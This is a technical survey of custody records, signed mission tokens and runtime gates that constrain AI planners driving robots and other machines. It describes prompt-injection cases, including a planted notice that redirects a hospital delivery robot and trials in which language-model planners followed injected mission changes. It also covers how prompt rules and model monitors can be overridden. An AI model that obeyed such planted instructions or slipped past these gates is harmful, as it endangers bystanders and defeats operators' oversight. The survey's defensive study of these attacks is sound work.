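# Chain of custody and runtime containment for the physical actions of AI agents

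## How an AI agent's proposal becomes physical motion

An embodied agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose outputs move a physical machine, such as a robot arm, a vehicle, a drone or an excavator. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places these systems in the overlap between classical industrial robots, which have little autonomy, and software agents such as virtual assistants, which have some autonomy but no body. The paper also acknowledges that the label is partly marketing, since engineers have studied robots and their safety for decades. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the related term "physical AI" as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

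An engineer programs a conventional factory robot in advance, so whoever approves the program has in effect approved the movements. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models break this arrangement because they generate their plans while the robot is running. As a result, nobody has read the plan before the robot moves. This raises two questions about every movement. The first is who permitted it and whether the machine did what that person permitted. The second is what stops the machine when conditions turn dangerous. Access control, secure logging and machine safety are old engineering fields with well-tested answers to parts of both questions. Most of the systems that apply those answers to AI agents date from 2026, and their developers have tested them mainly in simulation.

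### One command in a warehouse

Suppose a worker tells a mobile robot to "move to the target pallet", an example from Or's review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026). The instruction goes to the planner, the learned model that proposes actions. The robot's software also holds an estimate of the surroundings, including the robot's position, the clear distance ahead and a map of permitted and restricted zones.

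Planners may express their proposals as structured tool calls, a few lines of Python or plain text, so a translator converts each proposal into a standard action format. In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), an action has fields for its type, the object, the starting place and destination, numbers such as speed and force, the tool, and the provenance of each value, meaning the channel through which it entered the system. The pallet run might become "navigate, pallet 17, from the dock to bay 4, at most one metre per second". If a field is missing or ambiguous, the system has to reject the action or request clarification; the translator may not guess, for example by choosing the nearest pallet. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for AI agents in general, includes the same step to remove differences in wording before any check.

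The standardised action then reaches a gate, which checks it and decides whether it may go on to the machine's controller. Cardenas and colleagues built a gate for robots that run ROS 2, a common middleware that carries messages between a robot's programs, and used it on a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Their gate compares each call with a list of permitted interfaces. On the wheeled robot, it also limits direct velocity commands to 1.0 metre per second and 1.5 radians per second of turning. The gate returns a blocked call to the model with a reason, so that the model can plan again, and the log records both blocked and allowed calls. The gate can cap the speed in a velocity command, but when the model sends a destination, it can only allow or refuse the request, and the navigation software downstream chooses the route and speeds. Cardenas and colleagues say that these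 checks are not a formal safety certificate and that collision avoidance needs further layers.

Dispatch is the release of an approved action to the controller. The controller breaks the goal down into rapid small corrections, the actuators (here the wheel motors) turn them into force, and the robot rolls down the aisle, which is the physical effect. Sensors then supply the observation that closes the loop. In *HoloAgent-0* (2026), a software framework for such robots, one set of message channels carries skill calls down to the robot and another carries progress, failures and sensor health back up. The return path matters because, as *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) reports, a language model without explicit feedback on a failed action may invent a plausible but wrong cause for the failure. It would then plan the next step on that basis.

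### Two kinds of planner

In the first of the two main designs, a language model calls robot skills, ready-made routines such as "navigate", "pick" and "place". The planner in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* has a single tool for changing the world, and each call executes exactly one high-level action. Steps are few and slow, and the models that Cardenas and colleagues tested took one to three seconds per step. Each step also has a name and an object, so ordinary program logic can check it. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate that checks for steps whose preconditions do not hold, such as picking up an object that the robot has not yet located or placing something in a closed container. Across four models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 such steps before they reached the actuator. The weakest planner's rate of successful steps, as reported by the simulator, rose by 0.107, while the gains for three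 more structured planners were smaller and not statistically significant.

The second design uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot movements. Its output is usually a series of positions for the joints or the hand. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, report that the model produces 5 to 50 positions a second and that a servo loop running up to 1,000 times a second converts each position into motor torque. Most VLA models run at only 3 to 10 cycles a second, but industrial robot controllers need 500 or more inputs a second, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026).

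Developers bridge part of the gap with action chunks, sequences of future movements that the model produces at once. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a model predicts ten actions and the robot executes five before switching to a new chunk. In a test on a real industrial arm, *vla.cpp* (2026) had the arm execute 25 actions at 20 a second and then wait for the next chunk, which took between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds to arrive, depending on the computing setup. New camera images don't affect a chunk while it runs. According to Zhang and Deng, a chunk typically lasts half a second to two seconds, and if something gets in the way during that time, the servo pushes towards the commanded position with growing torque until something yields or a limit trips.

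Checking each action is harder here because the checks must run many times a second, and each action is a list of numbers with no indication of which object the arm is reaching for or why. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts the available checks by speed. Geometric filters, which replace a proposed movement with the nearest one inside a safe region, are fast enough to run between the model and the controller. Checks that use a language model to interpret written safety rules are much slower. A geometric filter can therefore keep the arm away from a shelf, but it does not check whether the gripper is holding the right box.

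*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) concludes that a separate planner is preferable because it leaves a readable interface at which a verifier can work. The paper presents a system of that type, so it is not a neutral source, but its point about the interface holds for any system with named steps. Mixed designs keep some of this advantage. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one in which a high-level planner hands subtasks to specialised VLA models, and safety checks follow each subtask. A gate in this design can read a subtask such as "fetch the box from bay 4", but not the hundreds of movements within it.

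### What a body changes

Software agents raise some of the same problems, and the usual remedy is to check every tool call. *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) argues that these checks are no longer enough once a learned model is part of a robot's control loop. The model's output changes the robot's path, its computing time affects when the robot's other programs run, and its messages use network bandwidth. The argument does not apply to planners that work offline or whose plans a person vets before execution. The paper is also a position paper and has no finished system to support its argument.

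A robot's surroundings can change while it moves. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers one to three metres while a language model of the kind that Cardenas and colleagues used works out its next step. Even a correct decision to block an action is of little use, Or notes, if it arrives after the machine has physically committed to the movement. The machine also cannot always undo what it has done. Some software actions are final too, such as the financial transfers that *Faramesh* lists, but a programmer can often restore a deleted file from a backup. Perlo and colleagues stress that an embodied system's mistakes can have immediate and irreversible physical consequences, such as an injured passer-by.

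Unlike a database, which can report what it contains, a robot has to infer that it has reached the pallet from wheel rotations, laser returns and camera images, any of which may mislead. A system can keep running and appear confident while its picture of the world is wrong, a case Or calls "silent failure". In his warehouse example, the map is out of date or a pallet hides part of the aisle. A filter for harmful instructions passes the command because moving to a pallet isn't malicious. The low-level controller may also accept it, if it treats the old map as valid. Neither checks whether the evidence about the aisle is good enough to justify moving.

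### Custody and containment

In a criminal investigation, the chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence between the scene and the courtroom. It lets the court conclude that a knife shown at trial is the one found at the scene, unaltered. If the record leaves even one night unexplained, the defence can suggest that someone swapped the knife.

A robot's chain of custody follows an action from one handler to the next. NHIMG, a website about the digital identities of software and AI agents, applies the idea to agents in general, where it protects delegated authority rather than a physical object. According to the site, a log may show that an agent called a tool, whereas a custody record also shows who authorised the call, on what grounds, and whether the approval had a time limit. The site warns that vendors define chain of custody differently. Here it means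 an unbroken, checkable record that links a proposed action, its permission, its execution and its physical effect.

For the pallet run, the chain of custody starts with the worker's identity and instruction, the planner's proposal, and the permission that covers it. It continues with the dispatch of exactly that action, the controller's account of what it executed, and some observation that the robot is at the pallet. A receipt, which is a signed record of what a component decided or did with one action, can document a link, and a log keeps the receipts in order. If nothing connects the permission to the dispatch, a supervisor might have approved one route while the controller received another, and each record would look correct on its own.

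Containment covers the mechanisms outside the planner that restrict, replace or halt its actions while the machine is running, such as a speed limiter, a scanner that stops the robot when someone steps in front of it, a simpler controller that takes over, or an emergency stop. It is separate from custody, which establishes whether somebody permitted a movement and whether that movement is the one that took place. The scanner works the same way whoever sent the robot, and signed records alone don't slow the robot, even if they are complete. The gate serves both purposes because it can refuse an action and record the refusal. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) combines custody and containment in one governance layer between the agent and its execution, which covers capability admission, rule enforcement, monitoring, recovery, human override and audit support.

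### Permission and physical safety

A movement can be harmless but unauthorised. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a delivery robot ordered to carry a package from Desk A to Room 101. On the way, the planner reads a sign through the camera saying that the destination has changed to Room 103, and it replans. The new route involves no collision or speeding, so a gate that checks only for physical danger will let it pass, although the user never approved Room 103.

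Conversely, an authorized command can be unsafe. The warehouse worker may have the right to send the robot to the pallet, but someone may be kneeling in the aisle.

Chepuri and Srivastava therefore treat safety and mission permission as separate conditions. A safety policy S assigns 1 to an action *a* in state *s* if the action is safe under the model of danger in use, and 0 otherwise. A mission policy Π gives the set of actions that the signed mission allows in that state at time *t*. The controller receives the action only if S(*s*, *a*) = 1 and *a* belongs to Π(*s*, *t*). They also ask whether the robot can still make useful progress, since a robot that refuses every action would satisfy both conditions. In 240 attack trials with planted instructions, planners using two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, followed an injected change of mission 109 times. This was a preliminary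 test of planner outputs, without a robot or a simulator, but it is a fair reason to treat the planner as untrusted and to keep the power to grant permission outside it.

### The authorisation event

Robots, vehicles and drones differ too much to share one set of checks, but their checks can share a form of record. Or proposes the authorisation event as that record. For one proposed action it holds the following:

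- the proposed action, together with the observations and the time at which it arose;
- the state estimate, meaning where the system places the machine, the objects and the people;
- the constraints in force, from payload limits to restricted zones;
- the evidence on how far to trust the state estimate, such as sensor health and the age of the data;
- the decision;
- the fallback, if there is one.

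The gate makes one of five decisions: *authorise* the action, *modify* it (by lowering its speed, say), *block* it, switch to a *fallback* such as a safe stop or a backup controller, or *escalate* to a person. Or writes the decision as ρ = G(*a*, *s*, *C*, *e*), a function of the action, the state estimate, the constraints and the evidence. The planner's confidence is not sufficient grounds for authorising an action, because a model can assign high probability to an action based on a false picture of the room. His definition of silent failure follows from the same formula. It covers any action that the gate authorised but would have refused given the true state, and any action authorised on insufficient evidence, even if nothing goes wrong.

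*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software agents, also lists five decisions: allow, deny, modify, step up and defer. A software agent can defer a payment and nothing happens in the meantime, but a vehicle at speed keeps moving while it waits, so Or's list needs a fallback. He adds that a fallback is not automatically safe either, since a robot that stops suddenly in front of a forklift makes the situation more dangerous.

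Or's paper is a literature review and does not test any gate. It presents the event as a way to compare systems, not as a technical standard. Or is also founder and chief executive of STATE16, the company under whose name the review appeared, which is relevant to his argument that the field lacks an independent authorisation layer. The record is useful even if one rejects that argument.

### Signatures, hashes, nonces and expiry times

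A record of permission gives little protection if anyone can alter it or use it twice. Nearly every custody system for robots uses four techniques from ordinary computer security to deal with this.

A *hash* is a short value that a standard calculation produces from any piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same hash, so changing a digit in a speed limit changes the hash.

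A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a secret key signed a particular message. The signer computes it with the secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify it. In AuthGuard-R, the operator signs a hash of the structured mission rather than the original English sentence, which people could read in more than one way. The software must write the same mission as the same string of bytes every time, or an unaltered mission would fail the check.

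A *nonce* is a value meant to be used only once. The gate keeps a register of the nonces it has seen, so if someone records yesterday's valid order to open the loading door and sends it again, the gate finds the nonce in its register and refuses the order. An *expiry time* lets the gate also refuse an unused order that arrives too late, such as a week after it was issued, but only if the gate has a clock it can trust.

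Chepuri and Srivastava note that a signature does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written, and that signing an overly broad permission does not narrow it. A signature also protects only the message. Even when the chance of forgery is negligible, the robot can still drive to the wrong place if the software that estimates its position confuses two rooms.

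## Authorisation tokens for physical actions

AI agents usually work with credentials that stay valid for a whole session. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes the weakness this creates for software agents: an attacker who plants an instruction does not have to get past a permission check, because the agent already has the permission. A robot with standing permission to drive around a hospital has the same weakness. It is allowed to enter every corridor, so no access rule stops it from taking a package down the wrong one.

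An authorisation token replaces the standing permission with a signed statement of what one named machine may do, with which objects, where, within what limits and until when. A token usually covers a whole task, while a lease is a narrower permission for a single exact motion. Cryptographic signing is still rare among AI agents. *HDP* (2026), which proposes a signing scheme, cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which only one of thirty deployed agent systems signed its requests.

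### Compiling, confirming and signing a mission

In AuthGuard-R, the operator describes the mission in an ordinary sentence. A program called the mission compiler turns it into a structured mission, a form with fixed fields. The compiler may use a language model to suggest the entries, but they take effect only after ordinary code has checked the format and the operator has confirmed the content.

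If an important entry is missing or ambiguous, the compiler must request clarification. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example "bring the package to the office", which nobody can sign until the package and office are identified. The request "inspect the room" leaves open whether the robot may record, store or transmit images. The system then shows the operator a compact version of the mission and highlights any permission that creates a privacy or physical risk.

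Once the operator confirms, the compiler adds a version number and a fresh nonce, and the result is signed with the operator's key. The token T = (M, σ, cert) consists of the mission M, the signature σ and a certificate that identifies the public key the gate should use. The system keeps the original sentence so people can later see what the operator asked for, but the gate uses only the structured mission. Any change, such as a new destination, requires a new version and a new signature, and the old version becomes invalid.

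Each field of the mission rules out a particular misuse:

| Field | Misuse that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Robot identity | Someone presents a small service robot's token to an industrial arm that understands the same commands |
| Actions and tools | The planner switches on a video camera for a task that needs only navigation |
| Objects | The robot delivers a similar package with a different identifier |
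| Regions | A harmless-looking route passes through a private office or ends in the wrong room |
| Numeric limits | The planner uses more force, speed or time than the task needs, though still within general safety limits |
| State guards | The robot performs an action at the wrong stage, for example one that the mission allows only before pickup |
| Expiry time | Someone uses an old order after its purpose has passed |
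| Nonce and mission status | Someone replays a mission that the robot has already completed |
| Approval rule | One person alone authorises a step that requires two |
| Version | The planner continues with a mission that the operator has since replaced |

Some of these fields depend on information outside the token. The gate must compare the robot identity with one stored securely on the robot, because an attacker could rewrite a name that arrives over the network. The nonce works only if the register of completed missions survives a crash. If the robot restarts from an earlier backup, a completed mission may look new.

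The gate accepts an action only if every check succeeds. Chepuri and Srivastava write this as Auth(*M*, *a*, *s*, *t*) = *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₘ, where each *C* is one check on action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, and ∧ means "and". If the operator accepts either of two corridors, the signed mission has to list both, because the planner may not add one later. A refusal comes with a reason code, such as "object out of scope", which helps the system ask the operator a sensible question.

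The gate also blocks ordinary actions when its clock, register or policy checker fails. That could leave a robot stuck in a doorway, so a separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance. The robot needs no new signature to stop, relieve a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help.

### The notice about Station 101

Chepuri and Srivastava illustrate the design with a hospital robot. An operator signs a mission for the robot to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors. It may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver it to a different station.

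On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as an update and plans a route to Station 103, which the safety gate accepts. The authorisation gate refuses the route because its destination doesn't match the signed one. The robot can then stop and ask the operator, who can sign a new version for Station 103 if the notice is correct.

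This decision follows a rule about provenance. Each value carries one of eight labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or model. The policy lists which labels may set each field. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor may set the destination, the object, the permission to record or the number of approvals. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Text from the camera may influence the plan, but it can't change a signed field.

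A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. AuthGuard-R will therefore refuse Station 103 until someone signs the change, even though the notice may well be genuine. The medicine may arrive late, but nobody can redirect it just by printing a false notice.

Working field by field matters because a single planner prompt may contain the operator's mission, words from a sign and the model's own explanation, so one trust score for the whole prompt would be too crude. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a proposal for software agents, instead assigns a source to each action. It lets a user list trusted sources of instructions and requires the verifier to reject any action that originates elsewhere. This is simpler to apply, but a robot's action often combines a signed destination with an obstacle position from a sensor, and a single source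 label can't describe both.

### Approval by more than one person

An operator's signature is enough for a drive down a public corridor, but not for every action. AuthGuard-R calculates a risk score *r* from the type of action, the region, the object, the force, the effect on privacy and the current state. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, then determine how many people must approve:

- one person if *r* < τ₁;
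- two people if τ₁ ≤ *r* < τ₂;
- *t* people out of a group of *n* if *r* ≥ τ₂.

Entering a restricted area might require approval from an operator and a supervisor. Handling hazardous material might require three signatures from a group of five, as might disabling a safety interlock, a device that prevents a machine from running in a dangerous condition. The system can enforce the three-of-five rule with a threshold signature, a cryptographic method in which each member holds a share of the key and at least three members must take part to produce a valid signature.

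The thresholds are set in the signed mission or in a separately authenticated organisational policy. The gate scores the standardised action, so the planner cannot make a step look less risky by describing it in milder words. Chepuri and Srivastava also want each approval to cover one mission version and one action, so that approving entry to one restricted room does not give the robot access to the others. This protection adds delay, since the wait for a supervisor may be far longer than any calculation.

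### What the AuthGuard-R trials measured

Chepuri and Srivastava first ran a test without a language model. They wrote eleven actions that were physically safe but unauthorised, and seven that were legitimate. A safety gate on its own let all eleven unauthorised actions through, as its rules allowed. Adding the authorisation gate blocked all eleven and still let all seven legitimate actions through.

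They then ran the 240 trials with real planners. Each planner faced 60 trials with fixed planted instructions and 60 in which a second model revised the planted text after seeing the planner's previous answer. The instructions were meant to change the goal, the object, the area, the tools or the numeric limits, or to present an observation as an order.

| Planner | Followed fixed instructions | Followed revised instructions | Unauthorised actions that the gate rejected |
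|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions, a count that excludes attacks the planner itself had refused. The planners' results differed widely, although neither planner activated a tool that the mission had not granted. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most kinds of planted instruction, but with the fixed texts it switched to the wrong object in all ten attempts. An operator who relied on the planner's own resistance would therefore get a different level of protection with each change of model.

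The gate's perfect score shows only that its code correctly checks a proposed value against a signed one, such as 103 against 101, which any correct program would do. The trials used neither a robot nor a full simulator, so they could not test whether a robot can correctly identify the room it is in, or how the gate performs when a mission's circumstances change over an hour.

There is even less evidence on wrongful refusals. The gate allowed seven legitimate actions, but even if these were a random sample of a robot's ordinary work, the result would be consistent with a gate that refuses about a third of that work.

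### HDP-P and the irreversibility classes

Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, defines an Embodied Delegation Token for robots, vehicles and surgical machines. The draft's example token authorises one industrial arm, identified by its serial number, to pick, place, and open and close its gripper. The arm may apply at most 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram object, and move at up to 0.25 metres per second. The token also bars the arm from a staff zone and an electrical cabinet.

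The Embodied Delegation Token includes a hash of the planner's weights (the numbers set during training), a field that AuthGuard-R's mission lacks. If someone replaces the model after the operator has signed, the hash no longer matches and the token fails. However, the example token does not list any objects, so it would not stop the arm from picking up the wrong part. It also lists forbidden zones instead of permitted ones, so the arm can still enter a dangerous spot inside the work cell if nobody thought to exclude it.

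The draft's main addition is a classification of actions by whether anyone can undo them:

| Class | Meaning | Examples | What the action requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor, holding a position | An ordinary token of the base protocol |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Picking and placing an object, opening a door | A valid Embodied Delegation Token and a log entry |
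| 2 | Irreversible under normal conditions | Cutting material, dispensing a fluid | Confirmation from the person who issued the token, before the action |
| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | A surgical incision | Explicit permission in the token and independent confirmation by two people |

For classes 2 and 3, Helixar Labs requires the check before the machine moves, because logging a cut afterwards does not undo it. If no confirmation arrives in time, the machine must go to a safe stop. The checks run at the planning level, on a scale of 10 to 100 milliseconds, rather than in the much faster motor control loop. Helixar Labs acknowledges that a person who withholds confirmation could stall a robot indefinitely, and requires the emergency stop to work independently of the token system.

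Assigning the class is difficult because an arm makes almost the same movement when it sets a carton on a shelf and when it drops the carton into a shredder. The draft therefore requires the software to classify each action by the real surroundings, not by a simulation. In one of its hypothetical cases, a fast arm movement counts as class 2 because sensors show people in the bay ahead, so the amount of human approval depends on whether the robot's sensors detect them. In the usage example for *hdp-physical*, Helixar's software package for these checks, a command consists of a text description, a force and a speed but no class, so the checking software has to supply one. Helixar Labs has left open whether the classes should be defined in the specification or in separate rules for surgery, industry and road vehicles.

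HDP-P also now contradicts the protocol it is built on. Each Embodied Delegation Token must be a valid token of the base protocol, HDP, which Asiri Dalugoda of Helixar maintains as an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), in its version of 6 October 2026, states that a token "confers no authority". A service must not allow or refuse anything because of a token, whose purpose is to help people reconstruct events afterwards. HDP-P, however, blocks robot commands on the basis of such tokens.

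The change followed a criticism by the reviewer Alan Karp, who pointed out that adding a second permission system alongside an existing one gives attackers another target. The existing system may also register the new system's refusals as malfunctions. The same objection applies to adding a token check to a robot that already has its own access control, but it is weaker where commands can reach the motors only through the token check, as Chepuri and Srivastava require.

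HDP-P does not appear to have been tested independently. The available evidence comes from its promoter, Helixar, and includes the *HDP-P Physical Safety Demo*, in which a Gemma model plans movements for a robot arm and a visitor can inject an attack with the check switched on or off. A demo like this shows that the software can block a chosen command, but it does not measure an error rate.

### Delegation that can only narrow authority

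Robots also pass work to one another. If a robot arm sends a delivery robot a request to collect a package, the delivery robot must verify that a person authorised the request. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over one robot could command the rest.

RCAN's *Command Delegation and Chain of Custody*, part of a draft protocol for messages between robots, requires a robot to attach a delegation chain to any command it sends another robot. Each link records its issuer, the person the chain acts for, the time and the scope, and the issuer signs it. The receiving robot checks every signature and confirms that the person has the right to command it. It rejects a chain if it has more than four links, if any link is older than the limit, which is one hour by default, or if any link has a wider scope than the one before. It also rejects any command a robot sends without a chain.

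These rules tie each command to a person but constrain the command only loosely. In the specification's example, the scope of both hops is the single word "control", which leaves little to narrow from one hop to the next. The one-hour limit may also be too long for a hospital ward, where a patient can move into an empty bed within an hour of the nurse's order. As with HDP-P, its own promoters wrote RCAN, and its chapter on delegation includes no test results.

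The principle that delegation can reduce authority but never increase it comes from capability systems in computer security. In these systems, a program proves its right to do something by presenting a capability, an unforgeable object that stands for one specific permission. The macaroon, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, is a related device used on the web. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction to it, such as "only until noon". The holder computes a new signature from the old signature and the added restriction, and passes on only the new signature. Recovering the old signature from the new one is infeasible, so the next holder cannot remove the restriction.

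AgentCap applies the principle to AI agents. Its tokens specify an action *a*, a resource *r*, a budget *b* (the number of permitted uses), an expiry time *e* and a delegation depth *d*, which is how many more times a holder may pass the authority on. A delegated token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

Suppose a supervising agent may open a door three times before 14:30 and may delegate this permission twice in succession. It can let a second agent open the door once before 14:00, and that agent can pass the permission on at most once more. If the second agent asks for five openings, the request violates the formula and the system discards it. The gate checks a delegated token by verifying that every link in the chain back to the original is still valid. Cancelling the original permission therefore cancels everything derived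 from it.

For a robot, the formula would also need physical terms. A delegated force limit should be no higher than the original, and a delegated region should lie inside the original region. AuthGuard-R's fields contain the necessary values, but Chepuri and Srivastava bind each token to one robot and do not describe delegation between machines. HDP does not support narrowing. Dalugoda states that an agent must get a new token from the issuer to pass on less authority than it received. In the present version, the issuer also signs every hop with its own key, so a chain proves what the issuer recorded but not that each agent agreed.

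Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on software tasks such as banking and travel booking, but not on physical machines. They report that attacks succeeded less often with AgentCap in every combination of model and benchmark, and never succeeded when the model was GPT-5.4. They ran each condition only once.

### Consent across several robots

A rule against widening a permission works only when the original permission has clear boundaries, but people often consent in vague terms. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) describes four reasons why such consent loses its meaning as robots pass a task along. Physical actions may be irreversible, and consent becomes outdated while the chain runs. Robots further down no longer know the conditions under which the person agreed. Each robot can also interpret an ambiguous phrase reasonably while the chain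 as a whole produces a result the person never intended.

In his household example, a resident tells a home robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot assigns the kitchen to a second robot, which works with a third to throw away expired items. Most people would not expect robots to throw away their belongings when asked to tidy up.

Haklidir proposes a score for deciding when a robot should go back and ask:

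Γ = α·*IR* + β·Δ*t* + γ·*D* + λ·*A*

Here *IR* is the irreversibility of the action, Δ*t* the time since consent as a share of the maximum allowed, *D* the length of the chain as a share of the maximum, and *A* the ambiguity of the original words. All four run from 0 to 1, and the weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1. In his hospital example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a nursing robot, which delegates to a pharmacy robot, which delegates to a bedside robot. Three hours after the patient consented, the bedside robot is about to give oral medication. Irreversibility is weighted 0.4 and the other three terms 0.2 each. Giving the medication has an irreversibility of 0.6, which adds 0.24 to the score. Three hours out of a permitted eight add 0.075, a chain of three out of a permitted five adds 0.12, and an ambiguity of 0.3 adds 0.06.

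The total of 0.495 exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead.

The numbers are illustrative, and small changes to them can change the outcome. If the bedside robot had arrived after one hour instead of three, the score would have been 0.445 and would not have required the robot to ask. Two firmer rules in the proposal do not depend on the weights. One compares the action with a list of what the patient agreed to, which does not include medication. The other requires fresh human consent for any action with an irreversibility of 0.7 or more, whatever the total score. Haklidir has not built the system, and he describes his formulas as conceptual scaffolding. The proposal also has no way yet for a person to withdraw consent while a chain is running.

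His example also shows a gap in the token designs. In AuthGuard-R, the operator, who may be a nurse or a hospital scheduling program, signs the mission. A valid token proves that the hospital authorised the delivery, but it does not record whether the patient agreed to take the medicine from a robot.

### When the signed mission is wrong

A gate that enforces a mission exactly also enforces any mistakes in it. In an early scenario in Chepuri and Srivastava's trials, the robot was supposed to return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery. The mission left out that condition, so when the planner proposed an unjustified return, the gate accepted it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

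An overbroad mission can also make the provenance rule ineffective. Suppose the operator of the hospital robot gets tired of signing changes and lists Stations 101 to 110 as permitted destinations. Station 103 is now in the signed mission, so the false notice only has to influence the planner's choice among the ten. AgentCap's provenance check would let this pass because it accepts a value that also appears in a trusted source. Such a check cannot show why the planner picked a value, only where the value came from. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao concede that their tools cannot compensate for an overly permissive policy.

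Some errors are easier to find before anything runs. AgentCap includes an analyser that searches a policy for dangerous combinations of permissions and for legitimate tasks that the policy makes impossible. In a banking policy, it found a permission that no agent could obtain because other conditions conflicted with it. The analyser can detect such contradictions, but it would not flag a clear and consistent order to deliver to the wrong station.

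Nelson tries to help people write better permissions. His draft, from a company that sells such a service, bans natural language from the signed scope. It also describes a rehearsal in which the agent attempts the task in a closed environment without access to anything real. The system records what the agent tries to use, drafts a scope from the record and shows the user a plain-language summary to approve. A robot would have to rehearse in a simulator, and the draft scope would miss whatever the simulator leaves out, such as a closed station. If the agent tried to use more than it needed during the rehearsal, the scope would also be too wide unless the user noticed.

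Narrow missions reduce the damage from a mistake but require more signatures. Haklidir warns that people who face constant requests start to approve them without reading. The AuthGuard-R trials did not measure how often operators overlook an error in the mission on their screen, although the gate treats whatever they confirm as correct.

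## Checking permission at dispatch and during execution

A mission token like AuthGuard-R's specifies what a robot may do, but it has no direct connection to the motors, so a gate has to ensure that they receive only motion commands the token covers. An operator may also withdraw permission while the robot is moving, so checking only before it starts is not always enough.

### Conditions for an effective gate

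In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that enforces access rules. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions, a reference monitor has to check every relevant access, resist tampering, and be small and well specified enough for people to analyse. Checking every access, known as complete mediation, requires a new check each time, even if an earlier one succeeded, because the facts behind the earlier decision may have changed.

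A safety rule in the planner's prompt cannot meet these conditions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of coding agents, explains that the rule and the untrusted text it is supposed to control reach the model through the same input, so the text can override the rule. A second model used as the monitor does not fully solve the problem, because it also reads text that the agent controls.

Complete mediation is difficult on a robot because several routes can lead to the same movement. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give a formal test for software agents that also fits machines. The set of routes to an action *a* is closed if, for every available path π,

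π ~ *a* ⇒ Governed(π, *a*) ∨ Denied(π).

Here π ~ *a* means that path π can produce the same effect as *a*, and ∨ means "or". Every such path must either go through the authorisation check or be unusable. For the action "lower the arm", the paths include the planner's command, a technician's handheld controller, a maintenance port and any other program that can send messages to the motor controller. On a robot that runs ROS 2 without its optional security features, any program on the same network can publish a velocity command.

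A gate that covers only the planner's route leaves the others open. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) makes this point about vetoes in general, noting that an action vetoed on one path may still happen through a maintenance route or a second command path. The paper also treats the power to update firmware or replace keys as important, since whoever holds it may be able to change the gate itself.

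The usual remedy is to give the gate exclusive access to whatever carries out the action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) does this for cloud systems by making every interface that can make changes reject all credentials except the broker's. On a machine, the motor controller could accept only commands that carry the gate's authentication code, or the gate could be wired into the only cable to the controller.

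Several people can give commands under exclusive access if their commands go through one point with a fixed order of priority. *AVD* (2026) describes a prototype wheelchair in which both the occupant and a remote operator can request motion. The occupant's joystick overrides the remote operator, whose commands count only while they are fresh. An on-board safety monitor overrides both, but it can only stop the chair. An emergency-stop button connected to the safety controller overrides all three. The button depends on that controller working because the prototype has no separate wired cut-off for the drive power.

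### One standard form for each action

*Faramesh* illustrates the conversion of proposals to a standard, or canonical, form with three requests to send the same email. One lists the fields in a different order, and another contains an extra space and an empty field, but all three give the same hash after conversion. The gate signs its decision together with this hash, and the email tool runs a request only if it comes with a matching signed decision. In the developer's own test, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly, without a decision, failed.

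For a robot, the canonical form also needs units and a coordinate frame, which defines the reference point and directions the system uses to measure positions. "One metre forward" leads to different places depending on whether "forward" is relative to the robot or to the building's map. The conversion must also keep enough detail to tell positions apart. If it rounds every destination to the nearest named room, two positions in the same room get the same hash, and approval of one also covers the other.

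The same command can have different effects, as when an excavator drives two metres and the same joint angles then put its bucket over a different patch of ground. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem in software, where someone might approve a code change for one version of a program and then apply it to another. The approval covers a manifest that records the action, the state it will apply to, the policy version and the evidence for each protected field. Any later change to these alters the manifest's hash, and execution fails.

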